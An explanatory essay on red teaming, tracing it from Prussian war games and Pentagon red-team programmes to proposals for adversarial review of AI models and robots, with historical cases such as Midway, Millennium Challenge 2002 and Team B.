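# Red teaming: from defence planning to AI and robotic products before release

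## What a red team is and how the idea reached AI

A red team is a group that an organisation appoints to attack or challenge its own plans, systems or assumptions, to find weaknesses before an enemy, a criminal or an accident exposes them. Armed forces developed the practice, computer security specialists adopted it, and from 2018 AI researchers urged AI developers to use it too. For a company that sells AI models or robots, red teaming is one form of pre-release adversarial review, which means any organised attempt, before customers get a product, to make it fail or cause harm.

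The blue team consists of the people who own or defend what the red team attacks. In a war game they command the home side's forces, and in a company they may be the engineers who built the product. A white team referees, setting the rules and managing what the red and blue teams tell each other. This role can be important because a red team often needs inside knowledge that the blue team may not want to share. According to *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the US Missile Defense Agency struggled to maintain the continuous exchange of detail that some of its red teams needed. The agency's director brought in a prominent white team to help the two sides communicate.

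### Three types of red team

The Board used the term "red team" broadly, for any group that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes or assumptions. Deliberate challenge distinguished red teams from other management tools, though the Board conceded that the boundary "is not a sharp one". It then named three types.

Surrogate adversaries play the enemy or the competitor. The US Army keeps such a force at its National Training Center, where it uses the tactics and equipment that planners expect of a real opponent to fight units in training.

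Devil's advocates criticise an organisation's assumptions and plans, and sometimes offer alternatives. The Board's example is the commission on the ballistic missile threat that Donald Rumsfeld, then a former Secretary of Defense, chaired in 1998. The commissioners examined the same data as the intelligence agencies, worked out other paths that adversaries might take, and reached different conclusions about the threat. The example is a loose fit, because a devil's advocate strictly argues against a proposal whatever their own opinion of it, and nothing in the Board's account suggests that the commissioners doubted what they wrote. The distinction matters because assigned and sincere dissent may not persuade equally well.

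The remaining type supplies judgment from outside the organisation's normal processes, often from people who have held senior posts in industry or government. The Defense Science Board, itself a general advisory board, gave only such boards as examples. Sponsors use them as sounding boards.

These types can discover different things. An opposing force can defeat a plan without asking whether it is aimed at the right enemy. A devil's advocate can raise that question, but cannot cite a defeat as evidence when the planners disagree.

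### How it differs from other kinds of testing

People now call so many kinds of test "red teaming" that it helps to ask who chooses the question for each exercise and whether the tester may attack the assumptions behind the product or plan. The last column of the table below shows how each activity would apply to an imaginary home robot that obeys spoken commands.

| Activity | Who chooses the question | May the tester attack the assumptions? | On the home robot |
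|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality testing | The developer, from the product's specification | No | Does it stop when its owner says "stop"? |
| Benchmark | Whoever wrote the test set, before testing starts | No | How many of 1,000 fixed commands does it carry out correctly? |
| Penetration test (a bounded attempt to break into a computer system) | Client and tester together, usually as a list of targets | Only inside the agreed bounds | Can an outsider get into its online account? |
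| Audit | The author of the rule or standard | No | Did the company run the safety tests it had promised? |
| Red team | The red team, within broad terms from its sponsor | Yes | Why does it assume that whoever speaks is its owner? |

In practice, these distinctions are less clear. If a sponsor gives a red team a list of forbidden outputs and asks only how often a model produces them, the exercise is close to a benchmark. Red teaming is easier to distinguish from auditing. In a memorandum it drafted for the Secretary of Defense to sign, the Board stated that red teams "are not an oversight function". An auditor looks for departures from a rule, whereas a red team, as the Board conceived it, should improve the blue team's skills or its solution. The red team's members may also conclude that the rule itself is the problem.

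### From Prussian war games to computer security

Popular histories trace the red team to the colours of the Kriegsspiel (German for "war game"). In the usual version, which Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar give in *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, the Prussian army adopted the game in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy.

Vego's *German War Gaming* (2012) dates the first version of the Prussian war game to 1811, when Baron von Reisswitz, a Prussian counsellor at Breslau, built it on a sand table. His son, an army lieutenant, published a revised version in 1824, which was the first to use red and blue for the opposing sides. The journal article *‘Game on!’ A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel* also gives 1824 as the year the army introduced the game. Vego's account of the 1824 rules describes red and blue only as opposing sides, but red clearly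 stands for the enemy in his account of Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff from 1891 to 1906. Schlieffen set follow-up problems that officers played mostly from the Red side, as Germany's opponent. This practice is closer to modern red teaming than the use of colours alone. The Prussian games also had umpires, forerunners of the white team, who took each side's written orders, told players only what they would know in the field, and ruled on the outcome.

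The colours did not pass straight from Prussia to the Cold War either. *A Distant Mirror* (Kuehn and Friedman, 2018) discusses "Blue versus Purple", a history of the US Naval War College and the Soviet Union in 1946, whose title suggests that the Soviet side was not yet red. By the time Rosenberg wrote the essay *Being "Red"*, about four decades after the Second World War, playing Red at the college meant playing the Soviet Union.

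The term "red team" dates from the early 1960s in the United States. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In the same period, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had a red team and a blue team examine which contractor should get an experimental aircraft contract. Neither team represented a foreign enemy, so the use of the term for any organised challenge is nearly as old as its narrower use for playing the enemy.

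The record of how red teaming entered computing is thinner. Pendleton and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency formed teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and that in the 1990s specialists known as "tiger teams" did much of what red teams do now. Their sources are recent trade websites, so the dates are approximate. The change in method is clearer. In a war game, an umpire decides whether an attack succeeds, and the players can dispute the ruling. A computer red team attacks the working system, and if its members get in, anyone can inspect the weakness. But a successful break-in gives little evidence of whether the organisation was protecting the right things.

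### The proposals for AI, 2018 to 2020

AI researchers took the idea chiefly from computer security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), written by 26 authors after a 2017 workshop at Oxford, surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. It recommended that AI developers make extensive red teaming a priority, above all in critical systems, and look for safety problems as well as security holes. It identified two areas as ready for red teaming. The first was the use of AI in cyberattack and defence, where many of the feared attacks were still hypothetical and an exercise could show how much skill each would take. The second was adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs built to make a model err, where theoretical papers were plentiful but systematic testing of AI systems in real use had barely started.

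The report left open whether red teams could catch most of the serious vulnerabilities or whether there was too much to attack. It also left open who should run the exercises, what would induce them to do so, and how organisations might share lessons without teaching the attackers. It did not settle what it would take to extend red teaming to AI in the physical world, or whether physical penetration testing, in which testers try to get past a building's locks and guards, offered useful lessons. Those answers matter because, as the report noted elsewhere, the more of a machine that software controls, the more a successful hacker controls. Its example was a Jeep that hackers first brought to a standstill on a busy highway. The same hackers later found ways to make it accelerate and to take over its steering.

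Newer kinds of AI have made the physical question harder to postpone. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a request by making these predictions one after another. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and spoken or written instructions, and outputs robot movements. A tester can try a thousand attacks on a language model in an afternoon without harming anyone, but each trial on a moving robot takes time and hardware and may hurt someone.

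In 2019, Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studies technology, urged organisations to put people in the room "who think about what could go wrong" before they deploy a system. Scammell's *Should AI Use Red Teams?* reports the speech, which she gave at a technology conference in Las Vegas. Tufekci was more worried about systems that work as designed than about intruders. Her examples were recruitment software that repeats the sexism of human employers, facial recognition that fails on darker skin, and a video recommender that leads a teenager from an innocent search to misogynistic material. Her red team is closer to the devil's advocate than to the surrogate adversary. She also warned that colleagues treat people who keep raising problems as spoilsports.

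In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) gave red teams the additional purpose of helping outsiders check what AI developers claim about their own systems. They recommended that organisations developing AI run red team exercises and share their tools and best practices. They argued that knowing a laboratory has a red team could give outsiders some reason to trust its safety claims, provided that effective methods exist and the laboratory demonstrably uses them. Both conditions were doubtful at the time because, by their own account, best practices were at an early stage and few AI developers had expertise in threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm, and with what access, skill and aim.

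Their remedy was a professional community of AI red teamers from different organisations, focused on some well-defined part of AI. Small firms could share the cost of a good team, and members would learn to recognise attacks that work against many systems. Brundage and colleagues saw two difficulties. Companies that would gain a lot from pooling what they know, such as makers of self-driving cars, are also competitors with secrets to protect. And if everyone tested in the same way, everyone would miss the same flaws and feel safe. Third-party auditors, whom they discussed separately, might in time assess the quality of the red teaming.

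All three proposals relied on analogies with computer security or military practice, or on common sense, and none included measurements of harm prevented. AI companies now follow them unevenly. Pendleton and colleagues complain that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it.

### From a finding to an avoided harm

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues listed as an open question whether any mechanism could promote the uptake of lessons from red team exercises. This may be the most important question on their list, because discovering a weakness does not by itself protect anyone. An exercise can prevent harm only after several steps. The red team must find the weakness and demonstrate it, which makes it a finding. The finding must then reach someone with the authority to act, and that person must accept it. Next, engineers must make a mitigation, a change that removes the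 weakness or reduces the harm it can do. Finally, a retest, meaning a second attack on the same spot, must show that the mitigation works.

Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of getting through all of them is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(removed) = P(found) × P(reported, if found) × P(accepted, if reported) × P(fixed and retested, if accepted)

Take some invented numbers, which describe no real team. The red team has a 0.8 chance of finding a given serious weakness. A finding has a 0.9 chance of reaching someone who can act on it, that person accepts half of what arrives, and 0.7 of the accepted findings end in a mitigation that survives the retest. Then

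0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.252, or about 0.25.

So a team that finds four in five serious weaknesses gets about one in four removed. Hiring better attackers hardly helps, because even a team that found every weakness would increase the share removed only to about 0.32. With the original team, raising the acceptance rate from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase it to about 0.45.

The Defense Science Board listed the middle of this chain among its conditions for a red team's success, along with a tolerant culture and careful staffing. An organisation must consider a red team's output seriously and be able to act on it in time, or the team becomes "merely another sideline critic". The Board rightly added that serious consideration does not imply acceptance. A manager may reject a finding because the fix would cost more than the harm, so the 0.5 in the example need not indicate negligence. The US Air Force's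 red team judged itself by the later links, counting a success when its data had changed a development plan or an acquisition programme.

Even 0.25 is an upper limit on the harm avoided by fixing that weakness. The fix prevents nothing if no attacker or accident would have reached the flaw, if an attacker can switch to an equally useful one, or if ordinary testing would have caught it anyway. Using a single figure also assumes that all findings are equally likely to be accepted, when acceptance probably depends on how much work or delay the fix involves. A team might see nine in ten of its easy findings fixed, while the one that would have delayed the launch is left unfixed.

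## How military red teams are staffed and run

When the Defense Science Board reviewed the Pentagon's red teams in 2003, its chairman, William Schneider, called their record "mixed at best". The review listed five general causes of failure, all of which concerned how an organisation had set up its red team or how the team behaved within the organisation, rather than the team's skill at attacking.

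### From charter to follow-up

A red team normally works under a charter from the organisation's leaders, according to the *Red Team Handbook* of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, which trained the US Army's red teamers until 2021. The charter should set out what the team may challenge and who will receive its conclusions. Members of the Board's task force who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear statement of their objective. The first cause of failure they listed was a red team that does not take its assignment seriously.

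A red team's instructions can be vague. Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* describes a hypothetical Arctic Command whose admiral wants a red team to supply independent thinking, improve decisions through independent analysis, and increase understanding of adversaries, allies and other parties. After a year the admiral would have no way to tell whether the team had done any of this. A more specific charter would name the plan the team is meant to challenge, the decision that depends on it and the date of that decision.

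The sponsor's rank matters because a red team raises issues that many people in the organisation would rather leave alone. The Board called the sponsor's protection "top cover" and thought it sometimes had to come from the very top. In the US Army's *Red Team Overview Brief* (2009), the red team belongs to the special staff and works for the commander or the chief of staff, so it does not answer to the planners it criticises. In a non-binding doctrine note of 2016, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted red teams to be separate from the intelligence staff in organisation, location and thinking, with different people approving each group's work even when both study the same problem. In practice, however, US red teams now sit mostly inside intelligence sections, and their members typically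 have no training in red-team methods, according to Oren's *Maximize Your Returns* (2026).

The Board warned that many very talented people lack the temperament or motivation for red teaming, and it especially valued imagination in members. Army teams consist mainly of officers but can include senior warrant officers, senior sergeants and civilian employees, according to *Red Teaming*, a leaflet on the programme from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies. Most red teamers serve for a while and then return to their ordinary jobs. The Board noted that this makes it hard for an engineer, for example, to challenge a chief engineer he has worked for and will soon work for again.

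Next the sponsor decides how much the team may know about its target, a choice the Board treated as something to vary on purpose. A team with the full design can look for deep flaws, while a team confined to public sources shows how far an outsider could get. In 2003 the Missile Defense Agency had a red team made up entirely of British citizens. They tried to learn all they could about the US missile defence system from foreign sources and unclassified American ones, without direct contact with the American blue team.

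The rules determine how freely red may use what it knows. If the organisers keep stepping in to protect blue, a win for blue means little. The Board judged that the war game Millennium Challenge 2002 had been more of a demonstration, though it was presented as an experiment with some free play for the opposing force.

A red team may attack a plan, critique it or do both. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, draws on a year with the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East and parts of Asia. Gerber points out that war games test a plan against the adversary's possible moves but may not test its assumptions about allies, supplies or politics. A plan can therefore do well in the game and still fail because a partner's army cannot do what the planners expect. Playing the enemy well is also hard. The Board found that teams in this role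 may give the enemy their own side's habits, or may have too few resources to give the blue team an interesting fight.

Red and blue teams also need to share what they learn, and the Board did not want them to treat the exercise as a contest with a winner. A red team that leaks its findings to outsiders loses the confidence of the people who have to act on them. Representatives of US Joint Forces Command, which was then developing new ways of fighting, told the Board that they needed red teams earlier, before large sums and people's careers depended on a concept. The Board agreed that organisations too often call in a red team after the trouble has started, but added that a heavy-handed team can end work on a promising idea if it arrives too soon.

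Gerber's account is most negative about follow-up, because Central Command's planners did not have to show decision-makers the red team's alternatives. Gerber proposes requiring that commanders receive the findings and that planners record why they set any aside. A revised directive introduced a similar rule for US intelligence agencies in 2015, requiring them to identify core assumptions in their products, present credible alternatives and document why they set those alternatives aside. Such a rule leaves a record to check if the plan goes wrong, without forcing anyone to accept a finding.

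### Independence and interaction

The Board thought that running a red team well largely meant managing the trade-off between independence from blue and interaction with it. Without blue's knowledge, a red team may attack an outdated or imaginary version of the plan, and blue can dismiss its members as outsiders who do not understand the work. But the more time they spend with blue, the more likely they are to share its view of what is reasonable. The Board warned that the bureaucracy can "capture" a red team, and that some teams do this to themselves by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants.

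A red team can talk to blue every day without depending on it, provided someone else controls red's budget, its members' careers and the approval of its reports. The Board's formula was "independence with accountability". The team should be free of the programme it challenges, but answerable to somebody for being relevant, punctual and discreet. This reduces the conflict between closeness and independence but doesn't remove it, because people who work side by side become friends, and the sponsor who protects the red team may also need the programme to succeed.

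### Four programmes compared

The Board looked at several programmes that struck this balance in different ways. The US Navy set up its submarine security programme in the early 1970s to look for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit against American submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Its analysts worked from physics and operational realities rather than guesses about Soviet culture or politics. They had access to the details of the submarine programme but answered to a senior official outside its management, who could order corrections. The Navy's own submarine hunters, which the Board called a "shadow" customer, could use the same discoveries against other countries' submarines. By 2003, after some three decades, the programme had moved on to terrorism and security in port.

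Missile defence had several kinds of red team. Threat-based teams worked out what devices an adversary might add to its missiles to get past the American defences, and had little contact with the blue team. The agency generally added their results to the threats it used to evaluate its system. Engineers, however, had to design the system against a separate set of threats drawn from intelligence estimates, so the red teams' work tended to have little effect on the programme. Capability-based teams looked for weaknesses in the actual system and questioned the blue team's assumptions about the threat, but they had trouble keeping up an exchange with the blue team.

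The agency's Countermeasures Hands-On Program began after a 1992 Defense Science Board task force worried that unsophisticated countermeasures were getting too little attention. Each mission gave about six young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees a problem to solve, but no classified information about the defences. They designed countermeasures, and often built them, using commercial software and electronics and standard machine tools. Several of the countermeasures flew in tests. This was a sensible way to represent an adversary with modest means, since a small state might be able to build anything that six recent graduates could, but it could not show what a well-informed adversary would do. After more than a dozen missions, the Board was still unsure whether the programme had much influence on missile defence.

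The Air Force team assessed concepts and technology across the service, and had the money and authority to run its own analyses and field tests. It pointed out faults and also recommended improvements to the blue (friendly) side. In one case the team counted as a success, the Air Force limited initial production and a later upgrade gave a better product.

| Programme | Staff | Access to blue | Answers to | Effect reported in 2003 |
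|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy submarine security | "Highly competent people", backgrounds not given | Details of the submarine programme | Senior official outside that programme, able to order corrections | Long life, but no example of a correction |
| Missile defence, threat-based | Mostly technical specialists from laboratories, research centres, intelligence agencies and contractors | Little contact | Not stated | Little effect on the programme |
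| Missile defence, capability-based | Drawn from the same kinds of organisation | Constant exchange intended, hard to sustain | Not stated | Not stated |
| Countermeasures Hands-On Program | About six young engineers, new for each mission | No classified information | Not stated | Working devices, doubtful influence |
| Air Force | Experienced staff | Regular exchange, with advice on improvements | Its own directorate, independent of project offices | Changes to development and acquisition |

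The comparison is weak evidence that red teams do better when they know the target well and answer to someone outside it. The Navy's team also had steady funding and a purpose that hardly anyone disputed, so its reporting line may have had little to do with how long it lasted. Its survival does not show that it had an effect either, and the Air Force team reported its own successes. The clearest lesson comes from the Hands-On Program, whose engineers could show the agency a working device without visibly changing its plans.

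### Product teams and enterprise teams

The Board also distinguished red teams that challenge a product or project from those that challenge the whole enterprise. A programme manager or operating executive sponsors a product red team. Its engineers, accountants and manufacturing specialists work to a fixed schedule and question assumptions about design rules, cost, time and quality. The Board's examples included efforts to cut the cost of a radar and raise production of an Army helicopter.

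A chief executive, board of directors or cabinet secretary sponsors an enterprise team to take on questions such as whether a defence electronics company should merge. The team examines the organisation's values and its capacity to change, and may pursue several lines of inquiry that lead nowhere. It may also conclude that the senior leaders are the problem. The Board noted that executives vary widely in how they take such news, and that some punish the people who deliver it.

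A product team can therefore fulfil its charter without questioning the decision to build the product. The Board did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from who sponsors the team and which assumptions it may question. A team told to get more helicopters out of the factory has no reason to ask whether the Army needs them. Similarly, a red team working for the manager of a home robot could show that the robot takes orders from strangers, yet never ask whether the company should sell it.

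The enterprise team's own weakness is that its members end up with a plan to defend, so someone else would have to red-team that plan. In the Board's scheme, they clarify the threat, develop alternatives and gather opposing views, but they then lead the discussion towards a solution, plan how to carry it out and manage the transition for several months.

### The Army's school at Fort Leavenworth

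The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, taught officers red teaming. The Army probably established it in 2005, the year given in the school's own handbook. Richmeier, reporting from the first graduation ceremony in *Army pilot program graduates students* (2006), also dated the school to 2005 and wrote that its pilot course had begun in January 2006. The U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006 as the school's starting date, which probably refers to that course. Gerber and Oren give 2004, which may refer to the decision to create the school.

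The pilot course lasted 18 weeks and had 18 graduates from the Army, Navy, Marines, Texas National Guard and civilian agencies. The instructors held seminars instead of lectures, and one panel included a former terrorist. The school also planned a nine-week course for people who already had some of the skills and a six-week course for team members who would not lead. By 2015 the leaders' course lasted about three months.

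Four principles organised the teaching. The first was self-awareness and reflection, which students practised by keeping a daily journal. The theory was that people who do not know why they believe something cannot judge it well. Groupthink mitigation covered ways to stop a group from agreeing too early or deferring to its most senior member. Cultural empathy meant working out why other people act as they do, without having to approve. Applied critical thinking covered taking arguments apart and generating alternatives. These principles reflect the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the Army had misjudged foreign societies as well as its own plans.

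Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020) quotes Mark French, the director of the Army's red teaming school, as saying that the Army would defund it from 1 October 2021 and use its $2.5 million for other priorities. Gerber confirms that the school closed in 2021 and says the Army named no successor. Oren found that an Army database still listed 235 red-team positions in September 2024, after the school that trained people for them had closed. A year later the Army removed the designated posts from its divisions, according to The Forge's *Farewell US Army's red team, long live red teaming*.

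Coverage in official doctrine did little to protect military red-team schools. Oren counted 61 mentions of red teaming in the Marine Corps planning manual and ten in the Army's, which runs to more than 400 pages, and took the Army's low number as a sign that it saw little value in the practice. But the Marines closed their red-team school a couple of years before the Army announced the closure of its own at Fort Leavenworth.

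### Two techniques on one plan

The school's handbook describes dozens of techniques. A key assumptions check and a premortem are among the simplest, and an invented plan shows how they differ:

*A flood has cut off a town of 6,000 people, who need 3 litres of drinking water each per day. Every morning for ten days, five Army tankers holding 4,000 litres each will cross the only bridge still standing. Local police will keep the road clear.*

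The town needs 18,000 litres a day and the tankers carry 20,000, so on paper the plan works.

For a key assumptions check, the group writes the plan's central claim where everyone can see it. In this example, the claim is that five tankers a day will meet the town's needs for ten days. The group then lists every assumption behind the claim, including unstated ones, and asks whether each must be true, how confident they are in it and what could undermine it. They keep only the assumptions the claim needs, number them and draw lines between any that affect each other. The handbook advises examining the assumption with the most lines first.

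| Assumption | Must it be true? | What could undermine it | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The river will not rise again | Yes | Rain upstream | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2. The bridge can carry a full tanker | Yes, there is no other way in | Flood damage to its supports | 1 |
| 3. All five tankers will run every day | Yes, because four carry only 16,000 litres | A breakdown, or water in the depot | 1 |
| 4. The town will stay about the same size | Yes, because 20,000 litres is enough for only 6,666 people | Villagers looking for shelter | 1 |
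| 5. The police will keep the road clear | No, because soldiers could do it | | Dropped |

The river has the most lines, although the plan never mentions it. If it rises, it could damage the bridge, flood the depot and drive more people into the town. But counting lines shows only how many other assumptions depend on a premise, not how likely the premise is to be false. The bridge has only one line, but a sensible officer would still send an engineer to inspect it before the first tanker crossed.

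A premortem starts by assuming that the plan has failed. The handbook takes the method from the psychologist Gary Klein and places it just before planners test a course of action in a war game. Everyone in the room must already know the plan. The leader announces that it is day four, the plan has failed and the town has no safe water. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. The leader then goes round the room collecting the reasons one at a time until nobody has any left, and no one may comment, groan or roll their eyes.

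A driver writes that one tanker broke down and there was no spare. A medic writes that people fell ill because a tanker had carried diesel the month before. A clerk writes that the convoy was stuck at a checkpoint because nobody had told the police it was coming. The group then goes back to the plan and assigns someone to deal with each cause. The transport officer finds a sixth tanker, so the other five can still deliver 20,000 litres if one breaks down, and the medic tests every tank before it leaves. The group keeps the list and reviews it during the operation.

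The premortem revealed the dirty tank, which the assumptions check missed because nobody had thought of clean tanks as an assumption. Someone imagining a single failure could easily overlook the link between the river and the size of the town, which the assumptions check revealed. Neither technique can produce a fact that nobody in the room knows or can imagine, which is a reason to invite the driver and the medic. Experiments are needed to show whether groups that use such methods make better decisions, because handbooks can't establish this.

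### Britain and NATO

Earlier British guidance dealt with independent red teams, but the third edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) promotes a "red team mindset", in which individuals and ordinary teams use quick techniques in their daily work. The ministry's reasons are that formal teams take time to assemble, organisations often lack the people for them, and events may move too fast. It still thinks a separate red team is best for complex problems, where an exercise can take several hours.

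The British handbook also defines "red team" more narrowly than the Defense Science Board does. It uses "red cell" for a group that takes on the viewpoint of an adversary or another interested party, and the ministry complains that people often confuse the two terms. The Board would have counted a red cell as one type of red team. NATO uses the name "alternative analysis" for an approach similar to red teaming, which it based largely on the previous British guide, and includes independent thought in its definition.

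Relying on a red-teaming mindset instead of a separate team loses independence, because a planner who questions her own assumptions still has the same information, the same boss and the same wish to finish. The Board accepted that an organisation's culture could make it, in effect, its own red team, but only "in some rare cases". The ministry's argument about cost still has force, since a red team will find nothing if nobody can spare the staff for it. Gerber suggests teaching all US planners to test assumptions and giving permanent red teams to the commands that continuously plan for complicated, high-stakes wars.

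Britain has an independent team at the top of defence, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge. It runs war games and red-team exercises on strategies before the ministry carries them out, and advises the Defence Secretary directly, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills wargaming and red teaming* (2023). Britain therefore keeps a separate team for the largest decisions, while encouraging everyone else to check their own work.

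### What practitioners' accounts can establish

Much of what outsiders know about military red teams comes from people who served on them, taught them or sold their methods. Their accounts are most reliable on procedure, which insiders are well placed to know. Gerber, who worked at Central Command, recalls that in 2013 its planners assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team challenged both assumptions. The planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no clear process for turning them into formal contingency plans without an order.

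The same account is much weaker evidence that the red team had good judgment. The team looks right about both Syria and Afghanistan, since Assad stayed in power until December 2024 and the Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021. But Gerber was writing in 2026, after the outcomes were known, and does not say how often the team challenged an assumption that turned out to be correct.

Claims about results deserve even more caution. Philip Browning, a retired general, told Oren in 2024 that expert red-team analysis had helped the 7th Infantry Division plan and fight in the 1989 US invasion of Panama. He was recalling events from 35 years earlier, long before the Army had a red-team school, and may have been applying a newer term to what was simply good staff work. The division also faced a much weaker opponent, and his account doesn't show how it would have done without the analysis.

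Zenko's *Red Team* uses seventeen case studies from the military, intelligence, security and business to identify best practices and common pitfalls. A failure that appears in both an airport regulator and an army is unlikely to be a quirk of either. But authors choose cases because they are instructive, so the cases cannot show how often red teams fail. The Board similarly based its conditions for success on its members' experience and what programme staff told them. These conditions are a good guide to what experienced people have seen go wrong, but they do not show how much difference any one condition makes.

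## What became of military red teams' findings

### Games and mock attacks

Between 1923 and 1935, when the US Navy had very few aircraft carriers, the Naval War College simulated a series of carrier battles on paper. The games showed that carriers could operate on their own instead of supporting the battleships, and the Defense Science Board credited them with influencing which ships the Navy bought. Players also noticed that a carrier did far more damage if it launched its aircraft together instead of in small groups. Joseph Reeves, an officer from the college, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925, so he could apply this lesson without having to persuade another commander. Within a few years he roughly tripled the number of planes on the Navy's first carrier.

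It is hard to say how much credit the games deserve. The Navy got its first two large carriers by converting battlecruisers that a 1922 treaty forbade it to finish, and it also tested carriers in exercises at sea. Even the Board suspected that it took the attack on Pearl Harbor to end the Navy's faith in the battleship.

The Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway in four days of games that began on 1 May 1942. An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice to decide the result of an attack by American bombers, and ruled that nine bombs had hit the Japanese carriers and sunk two of them. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three. That saved one carrier, and the other was returned to play for a later stage of the games. Someone also asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank. The answer was vague. There was evidently no plan, and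 nobody made one. Many of the officers who would carry out the operation thought the planners were underestimating the enemy, but kept quiet. A month later American carriers did appear on the flank, and Japan lost four carriers.

Most of this comes from a 1955 book by Okumiya, the umpire Ugaki overruled, and Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor. Ugaki died in 1945 and could not reply. His ruling was also less absurd than it sounds, because the imaginary bombers came from the airfield on Midway, and in the real battle the aircraft based there did not hit a single carrier. The unanswered question about the flank did more harm than the ruling.

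Sixty years later, US Joint Forces Command also put sunken ships back into play, in its war game Millennium Challenge 2002. The game cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, some in the field and some in simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the blue force could not intercept them. When blue's fleet came close, he attacked first, with cruise missiles and small boats, and the computers counted at least 16 warships sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

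The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. They then told red to switch on its air-defence radars where blue could destroy them, and not to fire on the aircraft bringing blue's troops ashore. Van Riper stepped down as red's commander before the end. He complained that the organisers had scripted the rest of the game so that blue would win, and that the command would now claim to have validated ideas it had never really tested.

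The organisers denied that they had fixed the result. They said red had been free to act as it liked in parts of the game. They also said thousands of troops had come to practise landings on particular days, and would have had nothing to do for the rest of the exercise if it had stopped at the first defeat. These were reasonable grounds for a restart, since a second run can teach something the first did not, but they did not make the second run proof that blue's methods worked. The command later conceded in its own report that it had restricted red to the point that the ending was scripted.

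It is unclear what the Navy learned from the sinking. Sailors already had reason to worry about small boats full of explosives, because al-Qaeda had crippled the destroyer USS Cole with one in 2000.

A red team's findings are harder to dispute when it attacks real systems. In June 1997 a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) attacked the Pentagon's own networks in the exercise Eligible Receiver 97, playing hackers who worked for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The team had no inside information and used software that anyone could download. It gained full administrative control of more than 36 government networks, broke into the computers of US Pacific Command and forged emails from trusted senders. John Hamre, who became deputy secretary of defense that summer, later recalled that messages from the attackers had appeared on the department's own machines.

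The Pentagon still took until December 1998 to set up a joint task force to defend its networks. By then real intruders, teenagers in California and Israel, had broken into its computers. Eligible Receiver probably contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command, which some accounts trace directly to it, but the command began work in 2010, after 13 years and many real intrusions.

### When challengers dispute the intelligence

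Congress created the missile commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld after a 1995 intelligence estimate concluded that no new country was likely to build, within 15 years, a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. The commission reassessed the threat rather than playing an enemy or breaking into a network. In July 1998 it concluded that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to, and that the United States might not notice the decision.

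Six weeks later North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but it had a third stage that the intelligence agencies had not expected. The next year the agencies began to estimate what a country could build as well as what it was likely to build, and Congress committed the United States to deploying a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

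Few red teams get such quick results, though the North Korean launch must have been much of the reason. North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in 2017, 19 years after the commissioners reported. This does not disprove their forecast of the threat, but only because they counted from the date of a decision that outsiders could not observe, which made the forecast almost impossible to disprove.

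In the 1976 exercise known as Team B, the challengers made larger errors than the analysts they challenged. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders examine the same secret data as the agency's analysts and write a competing assessment of Soviet forces. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet aims. The organisers chose its members because they took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the intelligence agencies did. The panel concluded that the CIA had spent too much effort counting weapons and too little studying what Soviet leaders wanted, which the panel believed was superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The conclusions reached the newspapers within weeks, that year's official estimate was gloomier than its predecessors, and opponents of arms control drew on Team B for years.

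Most people who have since compared the panel's claims with what the Soviet Union had think it overestimated the threat. It expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were about 235. It also found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the navy might therefore have deployed one in secret.

Pipes answered that critics had judged the panel on its predictions of weapons numbers, when its task was to explain Soviet strategy. Defenders have pointed to Warsaw Pact war plans, made public after the Cold War, that called for the early use of nuclear weapons. They also note that the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s, so a challenge was overdue.

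Team B's defenders have a point about strategy, but the panel's claims about weapons were poor. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernisation. If that is right, Team B took an estimate that was already too high and pushed it higher. No other panel had the job of arguing that the CIA was overestimating the Soviet threat. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that Team B's members represented only one part of the range of expert opinion.

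### Why such cases are weak evidence

People remember these cases because something dramatic came of them. They are less likely to remember an exercise in which red found a modest flaw, blue fixed it and nothing happened, or a warning that turned out to be wrong.

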